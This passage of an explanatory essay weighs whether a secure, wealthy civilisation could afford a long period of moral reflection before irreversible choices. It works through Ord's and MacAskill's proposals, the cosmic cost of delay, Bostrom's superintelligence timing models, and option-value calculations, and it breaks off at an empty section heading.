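# Can a patient, resource-rich civilisation afford to settle hard value questions slowly?

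## The proposal to make humanity safe first and settle its values later

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, having made itself safe from catastrophe, would postpone irreversible choices while it worked out what is of value. A choice is irreversible here if later people could not undo it, or could undo it only with enormous difficulty. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, both then at Oxford, gave the idea its best-known form between 2018 and 2020. They argue that the universe will last so long that a civilisation could spend centuries, perhaps even a million years, thinking and lose almost nothing.

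### What to do with a galaxy

A civilisation that could send ships to other galaxies and turn the matter there into almost anything would have to decide what to make. Some of its members might want as many happy lives as possible, while others might want fewer people with much better lives. Others might care more about knowledge, or beauty, or leaving most of the cosmos alone. Even perfect knowledge of physics and psychology would not end this disagreement, because they could agree on every fact about what each plan would produce and still disagree about which result is good. Hard value questions are questions like this one, about what is good or right, that further facts alone cannot settle.

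Population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people, shows how widely answers to value questions can differ. Totalism measures a population by adding up everyone's welfare. Critical-level views first subtract a threshold, the critical level, from each person's welfare. *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent defence of the proposal, explains that someone half a unit above the threshold therefore adds half a unit of value, while someone half a unit below it takes half a unit away. Suppose one plan would create 10 billion people with a welfare of 100 each, and another would create a trillion people with a welfare of 2 each. Under totalism, the first plan scores 1 trillion and the second 2 trillion, so the second is better. With a critical level of 5, the first scores 950 billion and the second scores minus 3 trillion, far worse than the zero scored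 by an empty galaxy.

What makes a single life go well is just as unsettled. Hedonists say it is pleasure and the absence of pain, while desire-satisfaction theorists say it is getting what one wants. The two theories mostly agree about people alive today, who tend to want what they enjoy. They diverge when a civilisation designs minds from scratch, because the most efficient way to satisfy a trillion desires need not involve much pleasure. *For A Deep Reflection* concludes that acting on the wrong theory would forfeit nearly all the value within reach, because a technologically advanced civilisation gets vastly more of what it aims at than of what it does not. This strong claim depends on the civilisation pursuing one theory single-mindedly, but it explains why advocates of the pause treat a philosophical mistake as a disaster on the scale of extinction.

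Digital minds would run on computers and might have experiences. Science may one day establish which programs feel anything, but not whether a program that copies itself a million times overnight deserves a million votes, or whether its owner may delete the copies. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from the research organisation Forethought, lists the legal rights of digital beings and the allocation of resources beyond Earth among the decisions that could become permanent once AI matches humans across nearly all intellectual work.

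Past moral mistakes make these puzzles urgent. If people had settled space a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and settlers leaving now might take factory farming. MacAskill often cites the example of Aristotle, who defended slavery even though he was brilliant and morally serious.

### Ord's three phases

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) proposes that humanity first reach existential security, then pause for the Long Reflection, and only then set about achieving its potential.

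The first phase concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of what humanity could achieve. Besides extinction, Ord counts a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a dystopia that nobody can escape. He uses "existential security" to mean that this risk is low and stays low. *What is existential security*, a commentary on the book, quotes Ord on the two kinds of work this takes. The first is preserving humanity's potential by escaping the dangers of the next few decades. The second is protecting that potential by building lasting safeguards, such as institutions that manage new risks from the day they appear.

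"Stays low" is the demanding part. If existential risk fell to 1% per century and remained there, humanity would last only another 100 centuries on average, which is about 5% of the time it has already existed. Ord's remedy is a risk that keeps shrinking. If it starts at 1% and drops by a tenth every century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe, however many centuries go by, is

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 0.905.

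He therefore speaks of a risk budget for the entire future, which each generation has to use sparingly. According to the commentary, a constant risk would also be acceptable if it were small enough. A risk of one in 100 trillion per year, sustained for a trillion years, adds up to about 1%. For a civilisation during a pause, the relevant figure is its annual hazard, the chance per year that something destroys it or takes away its ability to choose well.

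Once safe, humanity would have what Ord calls "room to breathe", and would use the Long Reflection to find out which kind of future is best. Ideally it would discover the true answer, if there is one. Moral realists hold that moral questions have answers that are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, and anti-realists deny this. Without a true answer, Ord would accept the one on which people would converge under an ideal process of reflection. He allows that they might never converge, in which case he would look for the best conciliation among the remaining views. According to *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's close reading of these passages, Ord imagines in an endnote that the rival worldviews divide up the galaxies between them. That would be a moral trade, an exchange between people with different moral views that each side judges an improvement.

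Humanity can act before the reflection is finished. Ord asks only that it be sufficiently confident in the broad shape of its aim before each "bold and potentially irreversible action", meaning any action that could plausibly lock in substantial aspects of the long-run future. Small or reversible changes can go ahead without this confidence. His examples of bold actions include re-engineering human biology and letting people take on a great variety of new bodily forms. Either might turn out to belong to the best future, but a society that tried it too early might be unable to reverse it. Because the definition requires only plausibility, an action can fall under it without anyone having shown that its effects would last.

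Ord considers a general rule that humanity should keep as many options open as it can, but notes that some options would destroy all the others. Deliberate extinction is the clearest example, and a strict rule would forbid it forever. He would rather delay such options, or require a large supermajority for them, in case people one day have good reason to take one. He similarly suggests that humanity might put its commitment to safety in something like a constitution, so that changing it would be very hard but not impossible.

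It is less clear who would do the reflecting. Ord compares the period to the Renaissance, but *Reading List Preview* points out that most people alive during the Renaissance took no part in it, so it is hard to say that humanity decided to have one. A long reflection run by people who enjoy reflecting could leave out everyone else's values while its participants sincerely believed they were acting for all.

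Some moral philosophy also cannot wait for the second phase. Ord grants that some ethical questions might be more urgent even than existential security. A philosophical review of *The Precipice* supports this using Ord's own estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next century. A reader who thinks the scarcity of hard evidence about unprecedented events calls for more scepticism could arrive at one in 1,000 instead. How sceptical to be is a philosophical question, and someone has to answer it before deciding how much to spend on safety.

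### From Parfit's hopes to a million years

The optimism behind the proposal goes back at least to the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. In the closing section of *Reasons and Persons*, *How both human history, and the history of ethics, may be just beginning*, Parfit (1984) dates the systematic study of non-religious ethics to about 1960 and ranks it as the youngest and least advanced of the sciences. He thought belief in God had held back free moral reasoning. As that belief declined, nobody could yet tell whether ethics would reach general agreement, as mathematics does, so he considered high hopes "not irrational".

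Michael Rosen (2013), in *Non-Religious Ethics*, disputes this history. He replies that mainstream Western Christianity taught that God commands what human reason can recognise as good anyway, rather than issuing arbitrary orders, which is why Catholic thinkers could borrow so freely from Aristotle. If Rosen is right, moral philosophy has had much longer than sixty years to reach agreement. Parfit's hope could still be reasonable, since it requires only that ethics has far to go, but the subject's youth would no longer explain why agreement hasn't been reached.

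Nick Bostrom based practical advice on a similar sense of ignorance in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He wrote that people may be too confused about value to say yet what a great success for humanity would look like, so they should preserve, and if possible improve, their ability to recognise value and act on it. Bostrom did not call for a pause, but his advice contains most of the argument for one.

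In a January 2018 interview, MacAskill imagined a stage of history in which ten billion people would debate what is of value for 10,000 years before anyone moved to the stars. He compared this to a young person thinking for a while before choosing a career. By September he was suggesting "perhaps" a million years, in a podcast with Lucas Perry quoted in the EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry. He justified the longer period by the length of the future that might follow. He put the end of the stars about a hundred trillion years away, and a million years is one hundred-millionth of that.

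Others have suggested different lengths for this period. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues wrote "perhaps tens of thousands of years" in the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre that ran from 2018 to July 2025, and named spreading to the stars as the decision that might warrant such a wait. They posed as a research question whether humanity is ever likely to be in a position that would justify a long reflection. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), the computer engineer Wei Dai spoke of thousands or millions of years, crediting the idea to MacAskill. Dai thought philosophy was unlikely to need billions of years but fairly likely to need at least a hundred, which for strategic purposes seemed to him not very different from a million. Ord's estimate is the most modest, a guess of "centuries (or more)".

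These numbers convey a rough sense of scale and aren't calculated from how fast moral philosophy advances. They range from a few hundred years to a million or more, which suggests how little anyone knows about that rate. Calendar years may also be the wrong unit. *For A Deep Reflection* predicts that AI will eventually do more reflecting in a few years than humans could do in a thousand, so a "Deep Reflection" might be over quite soon. According to the same essay, Ord has said he never meant the proposal as an exact plan, and a thousand-year freeze on progress is untenable anyway. MacAskill has also moved to a looser target, viatopia, a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.

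### The argument in seven premises

The proposal concludes that a patient, resource-rich civilisation that has reached existential security has time to settle its hard value questions slowly, and should do so before it makes irreversible choices. The argument has seven premises.

1. **Waiting costs little.** The affectable universe, the part of the universe that anything leaving Earth now could ever reach, shrinks with time, and stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the light. The premise is that these losses stay tiny beside what remains, and that the annual hazard is low enough for the civilisation to survive its own patience.

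2. **Waiting has something to gain.** Keeping a choice open until more is known can be worth a good deal, and economists call this gain option value. It exists only if the civilisation might learn something that would change what it does.

3. **Abundance frees people to reflect and to act on the result.** Ord (2020), in *The Long Reflection*, a magazine excerpt from his book, looks forward to people ending more of the world's injustices as their knowledge, coordination and abundance grow. The argument needs wealth to help in two ways, by giving people time to think about what is right and by making it cheap enough for them to do it.

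4. **Longer reflection gives better answers.** For a realist, better means closer to the truth. For an anti-realist it means closer to what people would endorse after thinking well. Many advocates also hope for moral convergence, in which people who began with different values reach the same moral view.

5. **Values do not drift meanwhile.** Value drift is change in a society's values that comes from causes other than good reasons, such as fashion or propaganda. Greaves and colleagues note the difficulty for anyone who defers a decision to later generations: those generations may know more and also want something else.

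6. **The large choices stay open meanwhile.** No earlier event, whether a war, a new technology or the founding of a world government, fixes the outcome before the thinking is done.

7. **The pause can be held and ended.** People have to be able to refrain from irreversible steps for as long as the reflection lasts, without freezing everything else, which the economist Robin Hanson thinks impossible. They also have to be able to stop reflecting and act.

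## What waiting costs

In 2003 Nick Bostrom estimated how many potential human lives are lost by delaying space settlement. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10 trillion stars, and that the resources around an average star could support 10 billion people. That makes 10²³ people alive at once. If each lives for about a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives. For people simulated on computers, who would need far fewer resources, he put the loss at about 10²⁹ lives per second.

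Despite these numbers, Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay would lose only a small part of the future that extinction would eliminate. Since 10 million years is 1% of a billion years, someone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible should accept a delay of over 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point.

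Bostrom assumed that future lives would be worth living and that value adds up across people, so one person's welfare counts just as much when trillions of others exist. He thought the conclusion would hold even if only a significant part of what matters adds up this way. People who think extra happy lives matter less and less once there are enough of them have even less reason to hurry, because they can get most of what they want from fewer galaxies.

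He also assumed that a life counts equally whenever someone lives it. Economists often discount future benefits instead, giving them less weight the later they come. At a discount rate of r per year, postponing everything by T years multiplies its value by e^(−rT). At a rate of 1%, a wait of 10,000 years leaves about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of the original value. For the same wait to lose less than 1% of the value, the rate would have to be under 0.0001% per year.

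Part of an ordinary discount rate reflects the chance that nobody will be around to enjoy the benefit, and that chance belongs in a separate estimate of risk. The rest is pure time preference, which means caring less about something only because it happens later. At 1% a year, pure time preference makes one death today worse than 10⁴³ deaths in 10,000 years, which is very hard to defend. It is also a poor reason to hurry to settle space. Light takes about 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, so anyone who discounts at 1% already gives other galaxies practically no value and should worry instead about delays to benefits nearer Earth.

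### Why galaxies slip out of reach

Bostrom counted the lives that a delay would prevent, and Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated how much of the universe it would put permanently out of reach.

Space is expanding, so the distances between groups of galaxies are growing. Gravity holds together the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, including the Milky Way, but it cannot hold more distant galaxies. Because the expansion is accelerating, the distance to a sufficiently remote galaxy would grow faster than a ship could cross it. Even light leaving Earth today will only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. This sphere, called the affectable universe, contains roughly 20 billion galaxies. In about 150 billion years, only the Local Group will remain within reach.

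The yearly loss follows from the radius R of this sphere. Let a(t) be the size of space at time t relative to its size today, so that a = 1 now. Then

R = ∫ c dt / a(t), from now to the end of time,

where c is the speed of light. The division by a(t) is there because a light year of travel covers less of today's map once space has stretched. As a(t) eventually grows exponentially, the total is finite. Waiting a year removes the first year of travel from this total, which shortens R by one light year. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so the share of the volume lost is about three times the share of the radius lost:

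3 / R = 3 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1 / 5.5 billion.

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies, for each year of delay. The proportion is nearly the same for slower ships. A ship at a tenth of light speed can reach only a tenth as far, but a year's delay also shortens its reach by only a tenth of a light year. The table gives Ord's figures, plus a row for 10,000 years calculated at the same rate.

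| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 10,000 years | about 0.0002% |
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |

Waiting the 10,000 years that MacAskill first imagined would therefore lose about one part in 500,000. Waiting a million years would lose one part in 5,000, and waiting 50 million years would lose 1%.

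One part in 500,000 is still some 30,000 galaxies, an immense loss by any ordinary standard. Ord argues that for most purposes the proportion matters more than the number. The benefits of waiting also grow with the number of galaxies, since a civilisation that finds a better use for one galaxy can apply it in every galaxy it reaches. If 10,000 years of reflection improves what happens in each galaxy by more than one part in 500,000, the improvement outweighs the loss. This reasoning assumes that a gain in one galaxy can make up for the loss of another, so it would not persuade someone who thinks each lost galaxy is a wrong that nothing can offset.

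A later departure can even mean an earlier arrival. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, compares a ship that leaves now at speed v₁ with one that leaves d years later at a higher speed v₂. Over a distance L, the later ship wins if

L / v₁ > d + L / v₂.

On a journey of a billion light years at close to light speed, going faster by one part in a billion makes up for a year's wait, and going faster by one part in 100,000 makes up for 10,000 years. A civilisation whose ships are already as fast as physics allows can't make up time this way.

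More resources can also make up for a late start. In one of Sandberg's examples, a rich group leaves at 83% of light speed for a destination 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group that can reach only 55% of light speed would need 361 years. If it first spends 7 to 40 years gathering resources nearby, it can overtake the rich group, arriving after 214 years at best. But gathering those resources means settling the neighbourhood first, which is one of the choices a long reflection would postpone.

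Stars also keep burning during a delay. Ord calculates that stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole turns 5.7% of its mass into light. The lost starlight would therefore matter little to a civilisation that could use black holes in this way. A civilisation that could live only on starlight would lose part of each star's shining lifetime as well as some of the galaxies. Ord has put the yearly loss in this case at about 4/R, with 3/R from space and 1/R from time. That is still a tiny loss, about one part in 4 billion.

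A civilisation may benefit from using energy late, because the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information falls with temperature, and the universe cools as it expands. Sandberg writes that using resources too early could waste a factor of 10³⁰. Ord treats such figures as upper limits, since computers may never work reliably at such low temperatures, and he notes that other researchers have questioned the whole approach. A civilisation also has to reach distant matter before it can save it for later, so the cooling is a reason to consume slowly more than a reason to leave late.

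### If dark energy is weakening

Ord's figures are based on the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. But in March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a project that maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, presented an analysis of three years of data suggesting that dark energy is weakening.

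Cosmologists disagree about how seriously to take the result. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes the Edinburgh astrophysicist Catherine Heymans, who is very convinced by it. The team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but the Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou is more confident that the team's interpretation is wrong than the team is that it is right.

The strength of the evidence that dark energy varies depends on which data are included. A Czech report on the project, volny.centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, gives the figures in standard deviations, which measure how surprising a result would be if dark energy were constant. DESI's own data reach 2.3. Adding measurements of the Big Bang's afterglow raises this to 3.1, and adding observations of exploding stars gives between 2.8 and 4.2, depending on the catalogue. Physicists usually require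 5 to claim a discovery.

Combining datasets can also create a false signal. Samsuzzaman Afroz and Suvodip Mukherjee compared the DESI distances with one of the exploding-star catalogues and found that the two fit together badly, according to mosregtoday.ru's *Иллюзия новой физики* ("The Illusion of New Physics"). Once they allowed for the mismatch, the evidence that dark energy changes weakened, and a constant dark energy fitted the data again. But Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of another project, the Dark Energy Survey, also do not quite fit the standard model. DESI's full five-year analysis, which should appear in 2027, may help to settle the matter.

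Who is right makes little difference to the loss from waiting. Weaker dark energy would let travellers get further before expansion stopped them, so R would be larger and the yearly loss, 3/R, would be smaller. Ord finds roughly similar limits as long as the expansion keeps accelerating. If the expansion continued but stopped accelerating, there would be no finite limit on how many galaxies a civilisation could reach.

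A Big Crunch or a Big Rip would set a deadline for everything. In a Big Crunch, which Schilling describes as remote, the expansion would reverse and the universe would collapse. In a Big Rip, dark energy would grow stronger until it tore even atoms apart. Either would be a reason for less patience on the largest scales, but neither is a reason to rule out a wait of 10,000 years. That wait would lose 1% of what is reachable only if R were about 3 million light years, which would require travel to become impossible within roughly 3 million years. The DESI results contain no evidence of such an early end.

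### If someone else gets there first

The calculation so far applies only if no other civilisation wants the galaxies. If others are also expanding, and each keeps whatever it reaches first, a civilisation that starts late will lose some galaxies to them.

Ord has described a simple model of how much volume a civilisation loses to its neighbours by waiting, building on work by the physicist Jay Olson. Suppose that civilisations arise an average distance D apart and all spread at a fraction f of the speed of light. Two neighbours that start together meet halfway, D/2 from each. If one waits a year, the other gains a head start of f light years, and the meeting point moves f/2 light years towards the one that waited. The radius of the waiting civilisation's region shrinks by a fraction f/D, so the region loses about 3f/D of its volume. If D is a billion light years and f is close to 1, each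 year of delay loses about one part in 300 million. That is more than ten times the loss from cosmic expansion, but a 10,000-year wait would still lose only about one part in 33,000.

A civilisation would lose a lot by waiting that long only if its rivals were much closer. The table applies the same reasoning to expansion at nearly the speed of light.

| Average distance between civilisations | Lost by waiting 10,000 years | Lost by waiting 1 million years |
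|---|---|---|
| 1 billion light years | 0.003% | 0.3% |
| 100 million light years | 0.03% | 3% |
| 10 million light years | 0.3% | 27% |
| 1 million light years | 3% | everything |

A 10,000-year reflection causes a 1% loss only if rivals are about 3 million light years apart, 300 times closer than in Ord's example. That is not much further than Andromeda is from us, and at this scale the positions of individual galaxies matter more than an average. A million-year reflection causes the same loss when rivals are 300 million light years apart, which is a good reason to prefer the shorter proposals.

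Nobody knows what D is, but humanity's existence is some evidence that it is large. If fast-expanding civilisations were common, one of them would probably have taken over the Earth before humans evolved. Sandberg points out that if they are rare enough, cosmic expansion will separate them before they meet, so none would lose resources to another by waiting. Ord thinks it more likely than not that humanity is alone in the affectable universe.

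A waiting civilisation could not rely on seeing its rivals in time. Ord shows that a civilisation spreading at half the speed of light would be halfway to Earth when the first light from its expansion arrived. The faster a rival spreads, the more of the distance it covers before it can be seen, so a civilisation that set out only after seeing a rival would reach much of the territory too late.

The model also assumes that anything rivals take is a total loss. The true loss would be smaller if they used it for something humanity would value after reflection, and larger if they filled it with suffering. Rivals from Earth might claim star systems while everyone else was still thinking, which could make the loss from waiting much larger.

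### The people who live through the wait

About 170,000 people now die each day. At that rate, about 620 billion would die during a 10,000-year reflection, many of them after suffering. That loss might be small relative to the whole future, but it would not be small to the people who suffered and died.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans across nearly all intellectual work. He adopts a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. In his 2003 article, he noted that speed matters more on such a view, since rapid progress might let some living people survive long enough to benefit.

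His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left to live. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

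which holds for any x below about 97%. Most of this tolerance for risk comes from the assumed cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33%.

Waiting can make the launch safer, so Bostrom next looks for the best moment. He starts with a risk of catastrophe p₀, which safety research reduces at a continuous rate r. The annual death rate is m₀ before the launch (1 in 40) and m₁ after a successful one (1 in 1,400). The wait that maximises expected years of life is

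t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Each additional year makes the launch less dangerous but also leaves more people dead before it happens. The best moment comes when these two effects balance.

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best wait is about 8 months for a starting risk of 20%, 9.4 years for 50%, and 13.8 years for 80%, according to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, it is best to launch at once, because too many people would die during the wait. Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is very high and research reduces it at a moderate or slow pace.

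Further assumptions shift these dates without changing their scale much. With a 50% initial risk and 10% annual progress, a 3% discount rate lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because it reduces the value of the centuries of life that a launch might bring. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. It rises to 8.4 years if people also value each extra year less the more years they already expect. When progress is slow, however, discounting can add centuries to the wait. For an initial risk of 80% that falls by 0.1% a year, a 3% discount rate turns an immediate launch into a wait of 612 years.

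Bostrom also considers a version in which safety research speeds up once developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then study that system directly. The gains come quickly at first and then dwindle, so the best pause at that stage often lasts months or a few years. Safety tests also help, because developers can launch early if a system keeps passing and hold back if it fails. He summarises his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach a capable system quickly and then be ready to slow down before launching it.

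Some people benefit more from speed than others. The old and the sick may not survive a delay, and the poor have less to lose and more to gain from a gamble. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour an earlier launch. The same concern applies to any long pause, since its keenest advocates may be healthy, comfortable people for whom waiting is easy.

Bostrom explicitly sets aside future generations, the moral status of digital minds, and other considerations that he regards as important but harder to handle. He also stresses that nobody fully controls the timing and that a badly designed pause could do harm, for instance by pushing research into military programmes. He therefore does not offer the models as a complete guide to policy.

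The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that these disclaimers are not enough. He points out that the models allow an immediate launch at a 95% risk of killing everyone, provided that waiting would not reduce the risk. The models give no weight to people's concern for future generations, and most people would reject such a gamble if asked. Häggström wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He also accuses Bostrom of using the narrow framing to deflect criticism, because Bostrom can always reply that he was only exploring one perspective.

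The objection about future generations is strong, because in the models the only loss from human extinction is the remaining lives of people who already exist, while the case for a long reflection depends on everything that could come afterwards. But it would be just as one-sided to ignore people alive during the reflection. Someone who dies of a curable disease in its third century doesn't benefit from wisdom gained many centuries later.

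Whether the reflection would cause such deaths depends on which benefits it postpones. Bostrom's models assume that longer life arrives with superintelligence, so delaying one delays the other. A society that already had the medicine could wait much longer. If the death rate before launch fell to 1 in 700, with a 50% initial risk and 10% annual progress as before, the best wait in his formula would grow from 9.4 years to about 41. As the death rate before launch (m₀) approaches the rate after it (m₁), the best wait grows without limit, because waiting shortens lives less and less. Bostrom notes that people might still want an eventual launch if it would make their lives much better and they discounted the future.

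Ord's proposal postpones irreversible choices, not progress in general. A society could still cure cancer, end poverty and relieve chronic pain while leaving the galaxies alone. It would have ample energy for this. According to Ord, humanity uses about 12 trillion watts, roughly a ten-thousandth of the Earth's full capacity.

Some benefits are harder to classify. A treatment that gives an 80-year-old the health she had at 20 could save her life without committing anyone else to a particular future. But Ord counts re-engineering human biology among the bold actions that should wait, and large enough changes to ageing might qualify. Copying a dying person's mind onto a computer is even harder to classify, because it might be the only way to save them but would create a digital mind before anyone had settled what rights such minds should have.

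## What waiting can gain

Waiting is wasted if it achieves nothing, even when it sacrifices very little. In the 1970s, economists studying when to destroy forests worked out what a wait can be worth.

### A forest that nobody can put back

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop land whose natural value is uncertain. Claude Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a similar problem: whether to build a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

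Suppose a government can clear a forest for farming now, or keep it and decide later. It knows what the farmland is worth but not the forest, because nobody has studied most of the species there. In an example from *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, keeping the forest for good is worth 320 if its species turn out to be valuable and 60 if they don't. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 either way. To complete the example, suppose the two possibilities are equally likely and clearing the forest at once is worth 200.

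A government that had to make a final decision today would clear the forest, because clearing is worth 200 and the forest's average value is 190. If it can wait and learn, it will keep a valuable forest (320) and clear a poor one (140), for an average of 230, which is better than the 200 from clearing at once. Henry proved that replacing uncertain values with their averages leads people to take irreversible actions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

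For a government that keeps the forest for now, the value of learning is

E[max(K, C)] − max(E[K], E[C]),

where K is the value of keeping the forest for good, C is the value of clearing it later, and E means the average over what might turn out to be true. In the example this is 230 − 190 = 40. It is never negative, because someone who learns more can always do what they would have done anyway. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, adds that the option to postpone has value only if people learn something by waiting, and the information has value only if they can still postpone.

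Waiting can be unwise even when learning has positive value. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning from the net value of preservation, which also counts what waiting gives up. Here, waiting is worth 230 with learning and 190 without it, so learning is worth 40. The net value is only 30, because the best immediate choice is worth 200. If clearing the forest at once were worth 250, learning would still be worth 40, but the government should clear the forest because waiting would be worth only 230.

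Studies of real cases have found that the value of waiting to learn can be small or large. According to the OECD, research on tropical forests in Costa Rica found that uncertainty justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the answers of 158 people implied that they would want more than 75% of what they would pay for the cleanup as compensation for giving up a year of learning.

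Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. A government that delays action on climate change keeps its money but lets the planet warm. Similarly, a civilisation that delays settling space can still choose its plan, but it permanently loses the chance to reach some galaxies.

### Paying for moral information

Arrow, Fisher and Henry considered facts, such as what a forest contains. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) apply the same reasoning to moral questions. They define moral information as anything, such as an argument, intuition or experience, that should change how strongly someone believes a fundamental moral claim. Its value is the expected value of deciding with it minus the expected value of deciding without it.

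In their main example, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give away. A malaria charity would use it to provide 100,000 extra years of healthy human life. A campaign to free hens from cages would improve the lives of 380 million hens for a year each. She is 99% sure that improving the hens' lives has no moral value, but she gives a 1% chance to the view that each hen's better year is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. On that view the campaign is worth 3.8 million healthy human years. Its expected value is 1% of that, or 38,000 years, which is less than the malaria charity's 100,000, so she should choose the malaria charity.

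Now suppose she could learn for certain which view is right. There is a 99% chance that the answer would not change her mind, and a 1% chance that she would switch to the hens and gain 3.7 million years. The information is therefore worth 37,000 years on average, or $3.7 million at the malaria charity's prices. If her total budget were fixed, she should be willing to spend up to 27% of it on finding out.

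Moral certainty is unavailable, so *Moral Uncertainty* repeats the calculation for a source that is right only some of the time. If the philosophical literature gives the right answer 90% of the time, consulting it is worth 18.5% of her budget. At 75% reliability it is worth 2.9%. At 70% it is worth nothing, because even if the literature favoured the hens, her belief would rise only from 1% to 2.3%, and the campaign's expected value would be 87,400 human years, still less than the malaria charity's 100,000. A somewhat reliable method of reflection can therefore have no value for a particular decision.

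These figures are the most she should give up to learn the answer, and she may be able to learn it for much less. The book also imagines a student, Sophie, who should be willing to give up about 16 years of a 40-year career to learn for certain how to weigh her family against distant strangers. But she might learn most of what she needs in a few years, in which case further study would not be worthwhile. Likewise, the later centuries of a million-year reflection would be justified only if people were still learning enough from them.

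### How long is too long?

To gain moral information, a foundation spends money, but a civilisation mostly has to expose itself to danger. An invented example shows how much danger it can accept.

A civilisation can follow one of two irreversible plans. The crowded plan fills the galaxies with as many happy people as possible, and the sparse plan creates far fewer people with much better lives. On the quantity view, the crowded plan is worth 100 and the sparse plan is worth 0. On the quality view, these values are reversed. The civilisation's credence (degree of belief) is 60% in the quantity view and 40% in the quality view.

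If it has to choose now, it should choose the crowded plan, which has an expected value of 60. If it could wait until it knew the truth, it would always choose correctly and get 100. Suppose instead that reflection finds the truth only half the time and otherwise leaves everyone's beliefs unchanged. Waiting is then worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80.

But something might destroy the civilisation while it waits, or ruin its ability to choose well, for instance by corrupting its values. If a failed wait is worth 0, waiting is better only if the chance of avoiding such a failure is more than 60/80, or 75%. If the chance of failure each year is h, the chance of avoiding it for T years is (1 − h)^T. So h must be less than about 1 in 350 for a wait of 100 years, and less than about 1 in 35,000 for a wait of 10,000 years.

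The less likely reflection is to succeed, the safer the civilisation has to be:

| Chance that reflection finds the truth | Value of a safe wait | Required chance of coming through | Highest hazard for 100 years | Highest hazard for 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 60% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 50% | 80 | 75% | 1 in 350 | 1 in 35,000 |
| 10% | 64 | 94% | 1 in 1,550 | 1 in 155,000 |
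| 1% | 60.4 | 99.3% | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 1.5 million |

A failed wait can still have some value. If it yields 20, perhaps because the survivors build a mediocre future, the chance of success required in the 50% case falls from 75% to about 67%.

Hazard limits how long a civilisation can wait far more than the loss of reachable galaxies does. By Ord's figures, a 10,000-year wait puts one in every 500,000 reachable galaxies out of reach, which lowers the value of a safe wait from 80 to 79.9998. Each year, a hazard of 1 in 35,000 does about 140,000 times as much damage as the loss of galaxies.

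At Ord's estimate of today's existential risk, one in six per century, the civilisation in the example could wait at most about 160 years. At 1% per century, it could wait about 2,900 years. If the risk shrinks as Ord suggests, leaving about a 90% chance of never suffering a catastrophe, a wait of any length would pass the 75% test. But if reflection had only a 10% chance of finding the truth, the limit would be just under ten centuries even with this shrinking risk.

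These limits assume that choosing immediately is safe. That may be roughly right for settling space, since a civilisation spread over many stars would be harder to destroy. But if the same dangers would continue after the choice, only the extra danger from waiting should count against waiting, and the civilisation could wait longer.

The chance of finding the truth presumably also grows as people think for longer. Suppose that the chance of still not knowing halves every thousand years. The value of waiting T years is then about

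e^(−hT) × (100 − 40 × 2^(−T/1000)).

At a hazard of 1 in 10,000 per year, the best wait is about 1,700 years. It rises to about 4,800 years at 1 in 100,000, and to about 8,100 years at 1 in a million. Even if the loss of galaxies were the only drawback, the best wait would be about 20,000 years, because by then there would be almost nothing left to learn. A million-year wait makes sense only if reflection is much slower than assumed here and the civilisation is extraordinarily safe.

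### When waiting gains nothing

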